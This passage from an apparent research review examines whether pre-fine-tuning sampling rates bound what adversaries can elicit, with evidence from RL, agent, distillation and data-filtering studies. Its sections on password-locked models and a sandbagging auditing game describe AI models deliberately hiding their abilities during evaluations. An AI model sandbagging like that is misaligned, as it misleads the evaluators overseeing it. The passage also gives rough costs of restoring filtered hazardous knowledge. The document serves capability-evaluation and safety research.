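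Krishnamurthy and colleagues note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because of how often the starting models succeeded before training. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, which their starting model could often solve with repeated sampling. The other experiment started with chains of at least three parts, where complete solutions were presumably much rarer. It also sampled 8 attempts per prompt instead of 16, which would have made finding a complete solution less likely.

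In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on two skills separately produced strong gains, with accuracy often above 69% on each, but little success on problems that required both at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improves the single skills. These negative results are weak evidence about an adversary's limits, because an adversary would train on the combinations.

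### Long plateaus and sudden learning

The clearest failure of the bound in these experiments comes from a programming puzzle. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The paper introduces a new, small programming language for the game, so no model could have seen solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given colour pattern.

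The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward did not improve the model, because no program passed all its tests, so every attempt received zero reward.

Sun and colleagues then gave each program partial credit for the share of tests it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test. But when they used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the pass/fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly climbed to almost 100%. They call this jump "grokking", a term for abrupt learning after a long period of little visible progress.

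The model probably received some rewards during the plateau. Each step included 768 attempts, so 450 steps included about 346,000. Even at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that would yield about 35 correct programs. A red team that stopped at step 400 would still have reported that training had failed.

The starting model failed on every one of at least 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,300, with 95% confidence. This means its average pass@1000 was at most 21%, while the tuned model solved nearly every puzzle. The benchmark version of the bound therefore fails at k = 1,000 and, on these figures, for k up to roughly 12,000.

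Partial credit made this possible. It contains more information than a pass/fail result but no example solutions, so an adversary who can write good tests for a task could supply it without knowing how to do the task.

The warm-up did not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose modestly and stalled, and no program passed all its tests. In another experiment, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. The starting model already had a few successes on this task, so a pass/fail reward was enough. Performance jumped to about 70% around step 200, and the tuned model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined separately trained features, up from nearly zero. Its success rate remained near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

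### Training on easier tasks first

A curriculum, or planned sequence of training tasks, can replace the warm-up. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. One involved matching repeated colour patterns, and the other reading colours as binary numbers. The model later mastered the target family if it had trained on the pattern puzzles, but levelled off at a low success rate if it had trained on the number puzzles. A red team that picked the wrong intermediate task would have badly underestimated the model, and it couldn't have identified the right one from difficulty alone.

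In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a curriculum to train five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem to find problems the model could barely solve. They briefly fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include enough solvable ones.

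Across the five models and three benchmarks, the starting models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts each. The tuned models solved 226 of these at least once, but failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

These gains stay within the benchmark version of the bound. On all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the tuned model's single-attempt rate was below the starting model's pass@256. On AIME 2024, for example, one tuned Qwen model had a single-attempt rate of 10%, while its starting model's pass@256 was 40%. The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so the experiment can't show what a curriculum would achieve with the model's own attempts alone.

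### Adding or suppressing a rare behaviour

If initial successes matter so much, changing their frequency should change what training achieves. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by training models to produce one particular film quotation. Before reinforcement learning, they used supervised fine-tuning to make the quotation more likely in some copies of each model and to suppress it in others. They measured each success rate on 10,000 samples, before and after training with a pass/fail reward:

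| Model | Unmodified | Quotation made more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

All the suppressed versions stayed at 0%. The pattern fits the coverage theorems, in which training depends on the probability that the starting model assigns to good answers. But the weak results at 0.48% and 0.31% don't establish a minimum starting success rate for training, because a model at 0.48% produces the quotation about once in 200 attempts, so a longer run or larger groups might well have worked. When the researchers rewarded approximate matches, the model that had reached 10.0% rose to nearly 50%.

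The same comparison on one AIME problem used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training. Pass/fail training raised that to 10.2%. When a second language model gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92.2%.

The starting rates in this experiment suggest a more modest conclusion than Clay and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can go beyond pass@k. At 3.9% per attempt, the starting model's pass@128 is already over 99%, so the bound at k = 128 holds. The experiment does show that a better reward can get much more out of the same starting model, so a disappointing run with a pass/fail reward can understate what fine-tuning can elicit.

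Partial credit had less effect on the version in which the researchers had suppressed the correct answer. That version learned to earn about 0.6 of the available reward but never reached the correct answer in 128 test attempts.

### Training before pretraining has finished

Another way to vary the starting model is to take it from different points in pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning alone, with supervised fine-tuning alone, and with the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

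As early as 4 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. It also raised pass@8 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that direct reinforcement learning expands what a model can do, and that the sharpening in earlier studies came from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded reinforcement learning.

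The measurements stop at k = 32, which is too few samples to settle that. If the starting model solved every problem 2% of the time, its pass@32 would be 48%, and just making those solutions more frequent would raise it. Its pass@10 would be about 18%, so even a fairly small k could be enough for the bound to hold.

Some runs from the earliest copies failed to improve at all with certain random seeds, and the main results exclude those runs. A single failed training run may therefore reflect the random seed rather than a limit on what training can achieve.

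Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on harder problems from MATH. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining considerably increased the gain from reinforcement learning, while quadrupling the model's size mainly raised its starting accuracy. Across these variations, copies with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Pass@k therefore seems useful for predicting how well training will work, even where it isn't an upper bound on the result.

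### Were the parts already there?

A sceptic can reply that these models learned nothing fundamentally new. Gemma could already perform F and G, Llama could already apply each string function, and training only taught them to combine these skills.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) analyses solutions to Countdown as trees in which each branch is a smaller calculation. The model learned to solve larger puzzles and to build tree shapes it had not trained on, apparently by reusing smaller calculations. It mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.

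Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning can come from choosing between methods the model already knows. They taught one model to solve symbol problems both forwards and backwards. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy on longer problems from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because it learned to match the method to the problem. A model that knew only the forward method went from 57.0% to 58.3%. They saw no new method emerge in any run.

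Yuan and colleagues answer that combining skills is itself a skill. Before training on pairs, their model typically failed on chains of three functions by ignoring all but one or misreading the order. After the training, it no longer ignored functions, and most of its remaining errors came from getting individual functions wrong.

If reinforcement learning can only select and combine existing skills, then pretraining sets the range of skills a model can gain, and developers should invest in richer pretraining data. The range is wider if reinforcement learning can also create component skills. So far, the experiments mostly suggest that it only selects and combines. In Qu's study, every version that had learned only F stayed at zero, and reinforcement learning on strings did not improve Countdown performance in models that lacked basic Countdown skills.

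For a safety bound, it hardly matters whether the model invented a step or only learned to put familiar steps in the right order. The bound concerns how often a tuned model completes the whole task, and Gemma went from no successes in 9,600 attempts to a 47.6% success rate. A working attack would be just as useful to an attacker either way. The reply is also too broad, because it would apply to any computer program, since every program combines instructions that a competent programmer already knows.

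### Small models, invented tasks and perfect graders

The models in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems that developers test for dangerous skills. A larger model might combine its skills more readily from the start, which would make the bound more reliable because the initial success rate would be higher and easier to measure. But it might also need fewer successes to learn from, and the bound would then be less reliable. These studies are too small to show which effect is stronger.

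The way researchers teach the component skills may also exaggerate the bound's failures. A model trained on thousands of single operations may learn to stop after one. More than half of the errors in Yuan and colleagues' starting model came from ignoring the other functions. A few worked examples in the prompt might have corrected that tendency and raised the model's pass@k without further training.

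Programs graded almost all of these tasks, and a model could not plausibly pass by luck. Partial credit was similarly reliable because the researchers had written the tests or knew the steps of the solution. An adversary working on a software exploit may have comparable grading, but one working on a laboratory procedure would usually have to judge partial progress without a reliable checker. Training could then reward mistakes that look correct.

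The weakness of the negative results is that the runs were short. Qu stopped after 150 updates, whereas the plateau in the Manufactoria experiment lasted about 450 steps. A model with no successes in a short run may need more attempts to find its first one, and an adversary who has the weights can keep sampling for as long as they can afford to.

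## Agents that act over many steps

In most of these experiments, an attempt was one written answer. An agent instead works in a loop, in which a language model takes an action, such as a web search or a computer command, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Breaking into a company's network or planning a series of laboratory experiments takes many such rounds. An agent's attempt therefore has a length and a set of tools, which pass@k does not account for.

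Running more attempts can't always make up for allowing too few steps in each one. Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of a film's director. It needs one search to learn the director's name and another to look that person up. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can succeed only by guessing or by already knowing the answer, even over a thousand attempts. Guessing might work for a nationality, but it won't work for a random password that the agent has to read on one machine and type into the next.

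### Pass@(k,T)

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) proposed pass@(k,T) in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* It is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may include at most T interactions with the environment. They compute it with the usual pass@k estimator, applied separately at each value of T. At T = 0, the measure is ordinary pass@k.

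An evaluator who reports a sampling bound for an agent has to give both the number of attempts, k, and the maximum number of actions per attempt, T. Otherwise, someone might compare a starting model limited to 10 actions with a fine-tuned one allowed 50, and mistake the effect of the extra actions for the effect of training.

Zhai and colleagues prove that pass@(k,T) never falls as the round limit T rises, because an agent can leave its extra rounds unused. Their measurements don't always follow this rule. On questions that compare two things, the starting model succeeded in 31.6% of single attempts with two searches allowed but only 18.6% with five. The proof assumes that a higher limit leaves the successful short attempts unchanged, but a real agent may keep searching when it should answer. A tester seeking the highest success rate should therefore try several limits.

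### Two-stage questions

Zhai and colleagues used this measure to test whether reinforcement learning lets an agent solve new problems. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it one tool, a search that returned the best-matching paragraph from a set of ten. The questions came from HotPotQA, a public collection that includes two-stage "bridge" questions like the one about the film director.

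They trained one version with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding only correct final answers. Another version learned by supervised fine-tuning from a worked example for each of the same 200 questions. They then sampled each model 64 times on 100 new bridge questions, with up to five searches per attempt:

| Model | Bridge questions solved at least once | Gained and lost against the starting model | Success in a single attempt |
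|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77 | n/a | 36.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost | 33.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 73 | 3 gained, 7 lost | 27.4% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, contrary to the results from mathematics. The evidence for this is weak. The starting and trained models differed on six questions, and if each question was equally likely to favor either model, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. A copy of the model saved 150 training steps before the end solved 78 questions, only one more than the starting model.

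They also report a bootstrap, which simulates repeats of the experiment by redrawing 64 attempts per question at the observed success rate. A question with no successes has an observed rate of zero, so the starting model fails it in every simulated repeat, even though 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%. The bootstrap therefore can't support the claim that the starting model couldn't solve the new questions with any number of samples.

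The comparison between the two trained models is stronger. The one trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the other missed, and missed one that the other solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, which is decent evidence that the models differ, although each comes from a single training run. The worked examples, which Zhai and colleagues built from a fixed template, may explain part of the difference. In 64 attempts per question, the model trained on them tried about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with about 40 for the starting model.

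Bridge questions also depended less on the second search than they were designed to. With 64 attempts at each of the 100 questions, the starting model solved 3 without searching, 67 with one search, 76 with two and 77 with five. It may have known or guessed the missing fact in many cases. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which every step depends on the one before.

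These results are all consistent with the sampling bound. On bridge questions, both trained models did worse than the starting model in a single attempt, so the benchmark version of the bound holds there even at k = 1. On comparison questions, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt success from 18.6% to 27.8%, well below the starting model's 43.4% in four attempts.

### Longer tasks and tighter limits

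*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, later study that used tasks needing more actions. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several kinds of task. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. In DeepCoder-MT, it writes a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. BFCL tests the use of software tools, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries.

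Sampling up to 128 attempts per task, they found that the trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as k grew. The same held on Terminal-Bench, a set of more realistic command-line tasks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for mathematics with tools, where training raised pass@k and average accuracy together. Both results differ from the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found without tools. (As before, a higher curve after training doesn't by itself break the sampling bound.)

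The advantage depended on how many turns the agent had. These are the pass@8 results for the 8-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO:

| Task | Full turn limit | Before → after, quarter of the limit | Before → after, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 34.0% → 31.9% | 58.5% → 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 42.8% → 31.5% | 56.8% → 66.5% |
| BFCL | 24 | 4.8% → 3.8% | 37.8% → 45.0% |
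| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 29.8% → 27.0% | 40.8% → 49.4% |

Training made the model worse on all four tasks when it had a quarter of the turns, but the trained model was already ahead on all four with half of them. Some tasks become impossible when the limit is very tight, but Zhu and colleagues found many that were still solvable and that both models failed.

In the BFCL row, the starting model's pass@8 was 4.8% with 6 turns and 37.8% with 24. An evaluator who computed the bound from the 6-turn runs would set it at about an eighth of what the same untrained model could do with 24 turns.

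Tight turn limits don't protect against an adversary either. Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns it had left. At a quarter of the limit, the GRPO-trained model beat the starting model on all four tasks. On BFCL, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 10.5%.

### Recovering from mistakes

To find out where the gains came from, Zhu and colleagues put the 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. When they inserted a mistake just before the model's turn, the trained version did better in about two-thirds of cases. After these mistakes, it finished the FrozenLake task 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the starting model, and the DeepCoder-MT task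 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9%.

The mistakes were artificial, either a random wrong move or code that a weaker model had damaged. But the pattern also appeared with real errors. When given 191 partial BFCL runs that contained a failed tool call, the trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

Better recovery fits the dependence on turn limits, since an agent needs spare turns to undo a mistake. It also matters for the bound because its effect multiplies over a long task, much as small improvements did in the twenty-step example. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 10% of steps and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the attempt. If training raises its repair rate from 30% to 80%, the chance of getting through a step rises from 93% to 98%:

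| Steps in the task | Success before | Success after | Attempts the starting model needs to match one by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7% | 36% | about 17 |
| 100 | 0.07% | 13% | about 200 |

The same training requires a larger k on the longer task, so a k that works for short exercises can't simply carry over to longer ones. (The improvements that Zhu and colleagues measured were smaller than this.)

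Zhu and colleagues also compared how likely whole runs were under each model. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Over a complete successful run, however, the trained model gave its own text a log-probability about 228 nats higher than the starting model did. They suggest that this gap is how training gets past the starting model's pass@k. But the gap is measured on the exact wording of a run, and an agent can word a successful run in countless ways. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 90% makes successful runs 900 times as likely, a shift of only about 7 nats, so most of the 228 probably reflects changes of style.

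### Rescoring METR's task lengths at pass@8

Evidence on larger agents is scarcer. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. After Yue and colleagues' paper appeared, a researcher with access to METR's data ran an informal check, counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded:

| Scoring | GPT-4 | o1 | Increase |
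|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8 times |
| Eight attempts | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3 times |

The researcher argued that if reinforcement learning explained the whole increase and only made existing successes more reliable, the pass@8 horizon should have improved barely half as much as the single-attempt horizon. Instead, the two improved by almost the same amount. But o1 may also have had a better base model than GPT-4, or reinforcement learning may help more on long tasks than on mathematics problems.

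The researcher called the check quick and dirty, and noted that the difference between the two increases could be noise. The chart also used the models that were best at one attempt, when it should have used those best at eight. METR's margins of error are wide in any case. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

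In these figures, o1's horizon with one attempt is longer than GPT-4's with eight. This would violate a bound at k = 8 if o1 were a fine-tuned GPT-4, but the two models may differ in much more than fine-tuning, and eight is a very small k. The comparison is little more than a reason not to assume that results from mathematics apply to agents.

### What a tester has to fix

A pass@k for an agent means little unless the tester states how long each attempt could run. Turn limits and token limits both matter, because an agent can use up its tokens on a few long outputs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that its agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. In AISI's later study of simulated network attacks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step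 Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose with the token budget and did not plateau.

A single long attempt is affordable, but the bound requires too many of them. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit. At that price, it would cost about $580,000 to show that pass@1000 is below 5% on a single task, since this takes roughly 58,000 failures.

A tester with a fixed token budget must choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools, splitting the budget raised average success from 41.7% to 60.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, splitting raised it only from 67.3%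 to 70.1%, and the single long attempt did better at budgets below about 23 million tokens.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, likewise found that lengthening one run has a different effect from adding parallel runs, so a tester can't convert one into the other at a fixed rate. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents at first gained more from continuing a run than from independent sampling, but later gained less. This suggests that a tester can use a few trial runs to find when continuing becomes less useful than sampling again, and start a fresh attempt at that point.

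Tools change what an agent can do within any of these limits. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves that, for any token budget, some problem-solving strategies fit within it only if the model can run code. An adversary will choose the tools, so a tester of hacking agents should include the scanners and debuggers that attackers use. For an agent that plans laboratory work, the tester has to decide whether to give the agent experimental results, real or simulated, before it plans the next step. Without those results, the test covers only the agent's ability to write a plan in advance.

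Evaluators also need a rule for how much feedback an agent gets, because it can try many answers within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points when the agent was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since a hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked. It is less realistic for laboratory work, where it may take weeks to find out whether a plan worked.

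Clock time is a separate limit, since a scan or a password search can run for hours while the agent uses few tokens. If the tester stops every attempt after two hours, p is zero for any attack that has to run overnight, however many attempts the tester makes. The tester also has to restore the environment between attempts, because a password or an open account left behind by one attempt would help the next, so the attempts would no longer be independent.

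## Fine-tuning with demonstrations and other outside information

Almost all the training runs described so far used the model's own attempts as training data. An adversary may also have access to worked solutions, technical documents or another model's answers, and the main argument for the sampling bound doesn't cover training on those.

### Why imitation can use rare solutions

In outcome-reward reinforcement learning, the average update weights each solution in proportion to how likely the model already is to write it, so a solution with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of one in a million.

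Supervised fine-tuning starts from a finished solution and minimises

−Σ ln P(token t | task and earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over the tokens of that solution. For a softmax model, the resulting push on the correct token's score is 1 − P. It is 0.1 for a token the model already expects 90% of the time, and almost 1 for a token it would choose once in a million tries. The less likely the model was to take a step, the harder training pushes it towards that step.

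A demonstration supplies all the tokens before each step, so the model practises late steps that it would rarely have reached alone. For a twenty-step task that a model completes once in a million attempts, one demonstration contains all twenty correct steps.

Information theory gives a rough idea of the difference. A solution that the model writes at most once in a million attempts carries at least 20 bits of information (log₂ of a million). A pass/fail result on one of the model's attempts carries about 0.00002 bits on average, because the attempt will almost certainly fail. Roughly 900,000 graded attempts would provide as much information as the one solution.

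Fine-tuning on outside information can raise a model's success rate far above the bound. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit number that the model has never seen. A guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right, so pass@1000 is one in ten million. After fine-tuning on a text that contains the number, the model could give it nearly every time. Pass@k would have been far below that success rate for any k an evaluator could practically use.

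### Distillation from a stronger model

A more interesting test than memorising a number is whether example solutions help a model solve new problems. Yue and colleagues tested this alongside their reinforcement learning experiments by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the starting model's at every k measured. Yue and colleagues concluded that the distilled model had learned new reasoning patterns from DeepSeek-R1.

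A teacher's solutions can pass on better reasoning habits, but also facts and techniques that the student lacked. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects. They distinguished accuracy, the average success rate in one attempt, from capability, which they measured by pass@k with k up to 256.

Kim and colleagues compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model: the starting model, DeepSeek's distilled version (trained on about 800,000 of R1's responses), and one they trained themselves. To make theirs, they sampled the starting model 256 times on each of 7,500 training questions and dropped every question it never solved. They then trained it on up to four correct solutions to each remaining question, taken from a different teacher model. They reasoned that these solutions would teach the model a style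 of reasoning but no new knowledge, because it could already solve the questions.

On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's version solved 21 questions within 256 attempts each (a pass@256 of 70.0%), while the starting model solved 17 (56.7%) and still had only 17 after 512 attempts. The version trained only on solvable questions improved from 60% to 68% on MATH500 with a single attempt, but the starting model overtook it as k grew. The starting model had solved 18 of the MATH500 questions between one and four times in 256 attempts. Of those 18, the reasoning-only version never solved seven, and DeepSeek's version never solved two.

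Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises capability only when it introduces new knowledge. Their experiment gives some support for this, but the two distilled versions also differed in other ways. DeepSeek's version was trained on at least 26 times as many solutions, from a different teacher, and without a filter that removed the hardest questions. More training on harder problems might explain the gain equally well.

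The reasoning-only version solved 68% of problems in one attempt, well below the starting model's pass@256 of about 97%, so it stayed within the sampling bound. The higher curve of DeepSeek's version doesn't by itself break the bound, but it shows that training can help a model solve problems the starting model was very unlikely to solve, as distillation did on MATH-Beyond.

A model can also learn from a teacher its own size. When Kim and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used correct answers from a copy of the model that had been through reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 74.2%, almost matching the copy's 74.8%. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string functions, training only on the starting model's own successes achieved little of the available gain.

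Other researchers reported in January 2026 that training on a stronger model's outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap they were measuring.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

When training on a few demonstrations raises a model's score, it is usually unclear whether the model learned a new skill or already had it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measures what the model can already do, so researchers can check how much of that ability a method recovers without the password.

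Their main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 competition mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code whose errors the model had to explain, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. In a fifth, artificial task, much smaller models had to apply simple functions in sequence.

On the three tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because the model can learn so little from a one-letter answer. Programming, mathematics and MMLU scores eventually came close to the scores with the password. Explanations of faulty code stayed well below that level when the locked model was trained on reference explanations, but training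 on demonstrations from the strong model it had learned to imitate nearly closed the gap.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B, an older, weaker model that was often wrong, the unlocked models did better than Llama-7B but often fell far short of their scores with the password. They point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. A red team with many mediocre demonstrations can still underestimate a model.

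Reinforcement learning was less reliable. With about 30,000 graded answers, it recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty code. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics, because training rarely found a correct answer to reinforce. It also failed on models that produced random tokens when locked. Starting with a few medium-quality demonstrations often made reinforcement learning much faster.

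The random-token models are the clearest counterexample to the sampling bound in this study. Without the password, an evaluator could sample one of them for years without seeing a correct program. Yet good demonstrations unlocked these models only slightly less efficiently than the others. An evaluator could have correctly predicted from the failed samples that reinforcement learning would work poorly, but could not have used them to bound what imitation could achieve.

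Samples taken without the password measure the weak behaviour that the model learned to imitate, however many the evaluator draws. With the password in the prompt, the success rate p is high, and pass@k computed from it might be a sensible ceiling. But an evaluator who has no password and doesn't know that one exists can't measure that p.

These models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons, because they practised giving good answers during training. In the artificial task, models that had learned the locked behaviour from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by later fine-tuning, though the total number was still small.

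### A blind test of hidden abilities

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), researchers at AISI and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested such methods under more realistic conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They gave a team of testers five models, and the testers had to find out which were "sandbagging", meaning performing below their true ability on at least one evaluation. Two models were sandbagging and three were benign.

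They classified only one of the five correctly when they could not train the models. In the next phase, they could use up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model per evaluation but chose to use only one at a time. For the model that underperformed widely, one demonstration always raised the score above what the model achieved with its password.

The other sandbagging model underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and the testers ran out of time to train on tasks that used tools. When the researchers later did this training, one demonstration raised the model's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the password. Training on a different task helped considerably with the first model but did almost nothing for the second.

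The method also produced false positives. One demonstration raised a benign model's score by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the testers continued to suspect it. A reference model they knew was benign gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy one winning game move for move. In the end, the testers classified two of the five models correctly.

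A gain in a benign model is a false alarm in a test for sandbagging, but it counts in full in an estimate of what an adversary could elicit, because the adversary gets the extra 10 points whether the model was hiding the ability or has just learned it. For the same reason, the password score is a poor upper bound on what an adversary could elicit.

When Taylor and colleagues trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, instead of training them on demonstrations of the task, they saw no improvement on the evaluations. They note that this kind of training had restored performance in some earlier password-locked models, including those that Hofstätter and colleagues studied in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Measuring p on a version of the model that doesn't refuse removes one cause of misleading failures, but others may remain.

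The study included only two difficult sandbagging models, both based on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so it can't show how often one demonstration would be enough in other cases.

### Knowledge the model never had

A model can also fail because it lacks the necessary facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created this situation by removing text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves.

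When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge.

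One demonstration can recover a skill hidden in a password-locked model, whereas teaching a model knowledge it lacks may take hundreds of millions of tokens. An evaluator who only counts successes may not be able to distinguish the two cases. A short fine-tuning run on a few good demonstrations would help, because a sharp rise in scores on new questions would suggest that the model already had much of the ability.

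These experiments show how much outside information a model needs before it can answer reliably. They don't measure the sampling bound directly, because many of the questions offer four choices, and 16 random guesses at such a question have a 99% chance of including the right one.

Fine-tuning on even 305 million tokens is inexpensive for an adversary who has the right data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that a fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. They removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering hurt the larger models more, and they cost more to restore. But fine-tuning the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, on proteins from the removed families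 restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

That was less than half a percent of the pretraining computation, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and would fit easily within the 1% budget in Anthropic's first policy.

Data may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents from an existing research collection, which reportedly cost over $200,000 to create along with its tests. They expect genuinely hazardous data to be harder to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues assume that the adversary already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

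Developers may be able to raise the cost by training against the unwanted subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during pretraining, took a training step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical research text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

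| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

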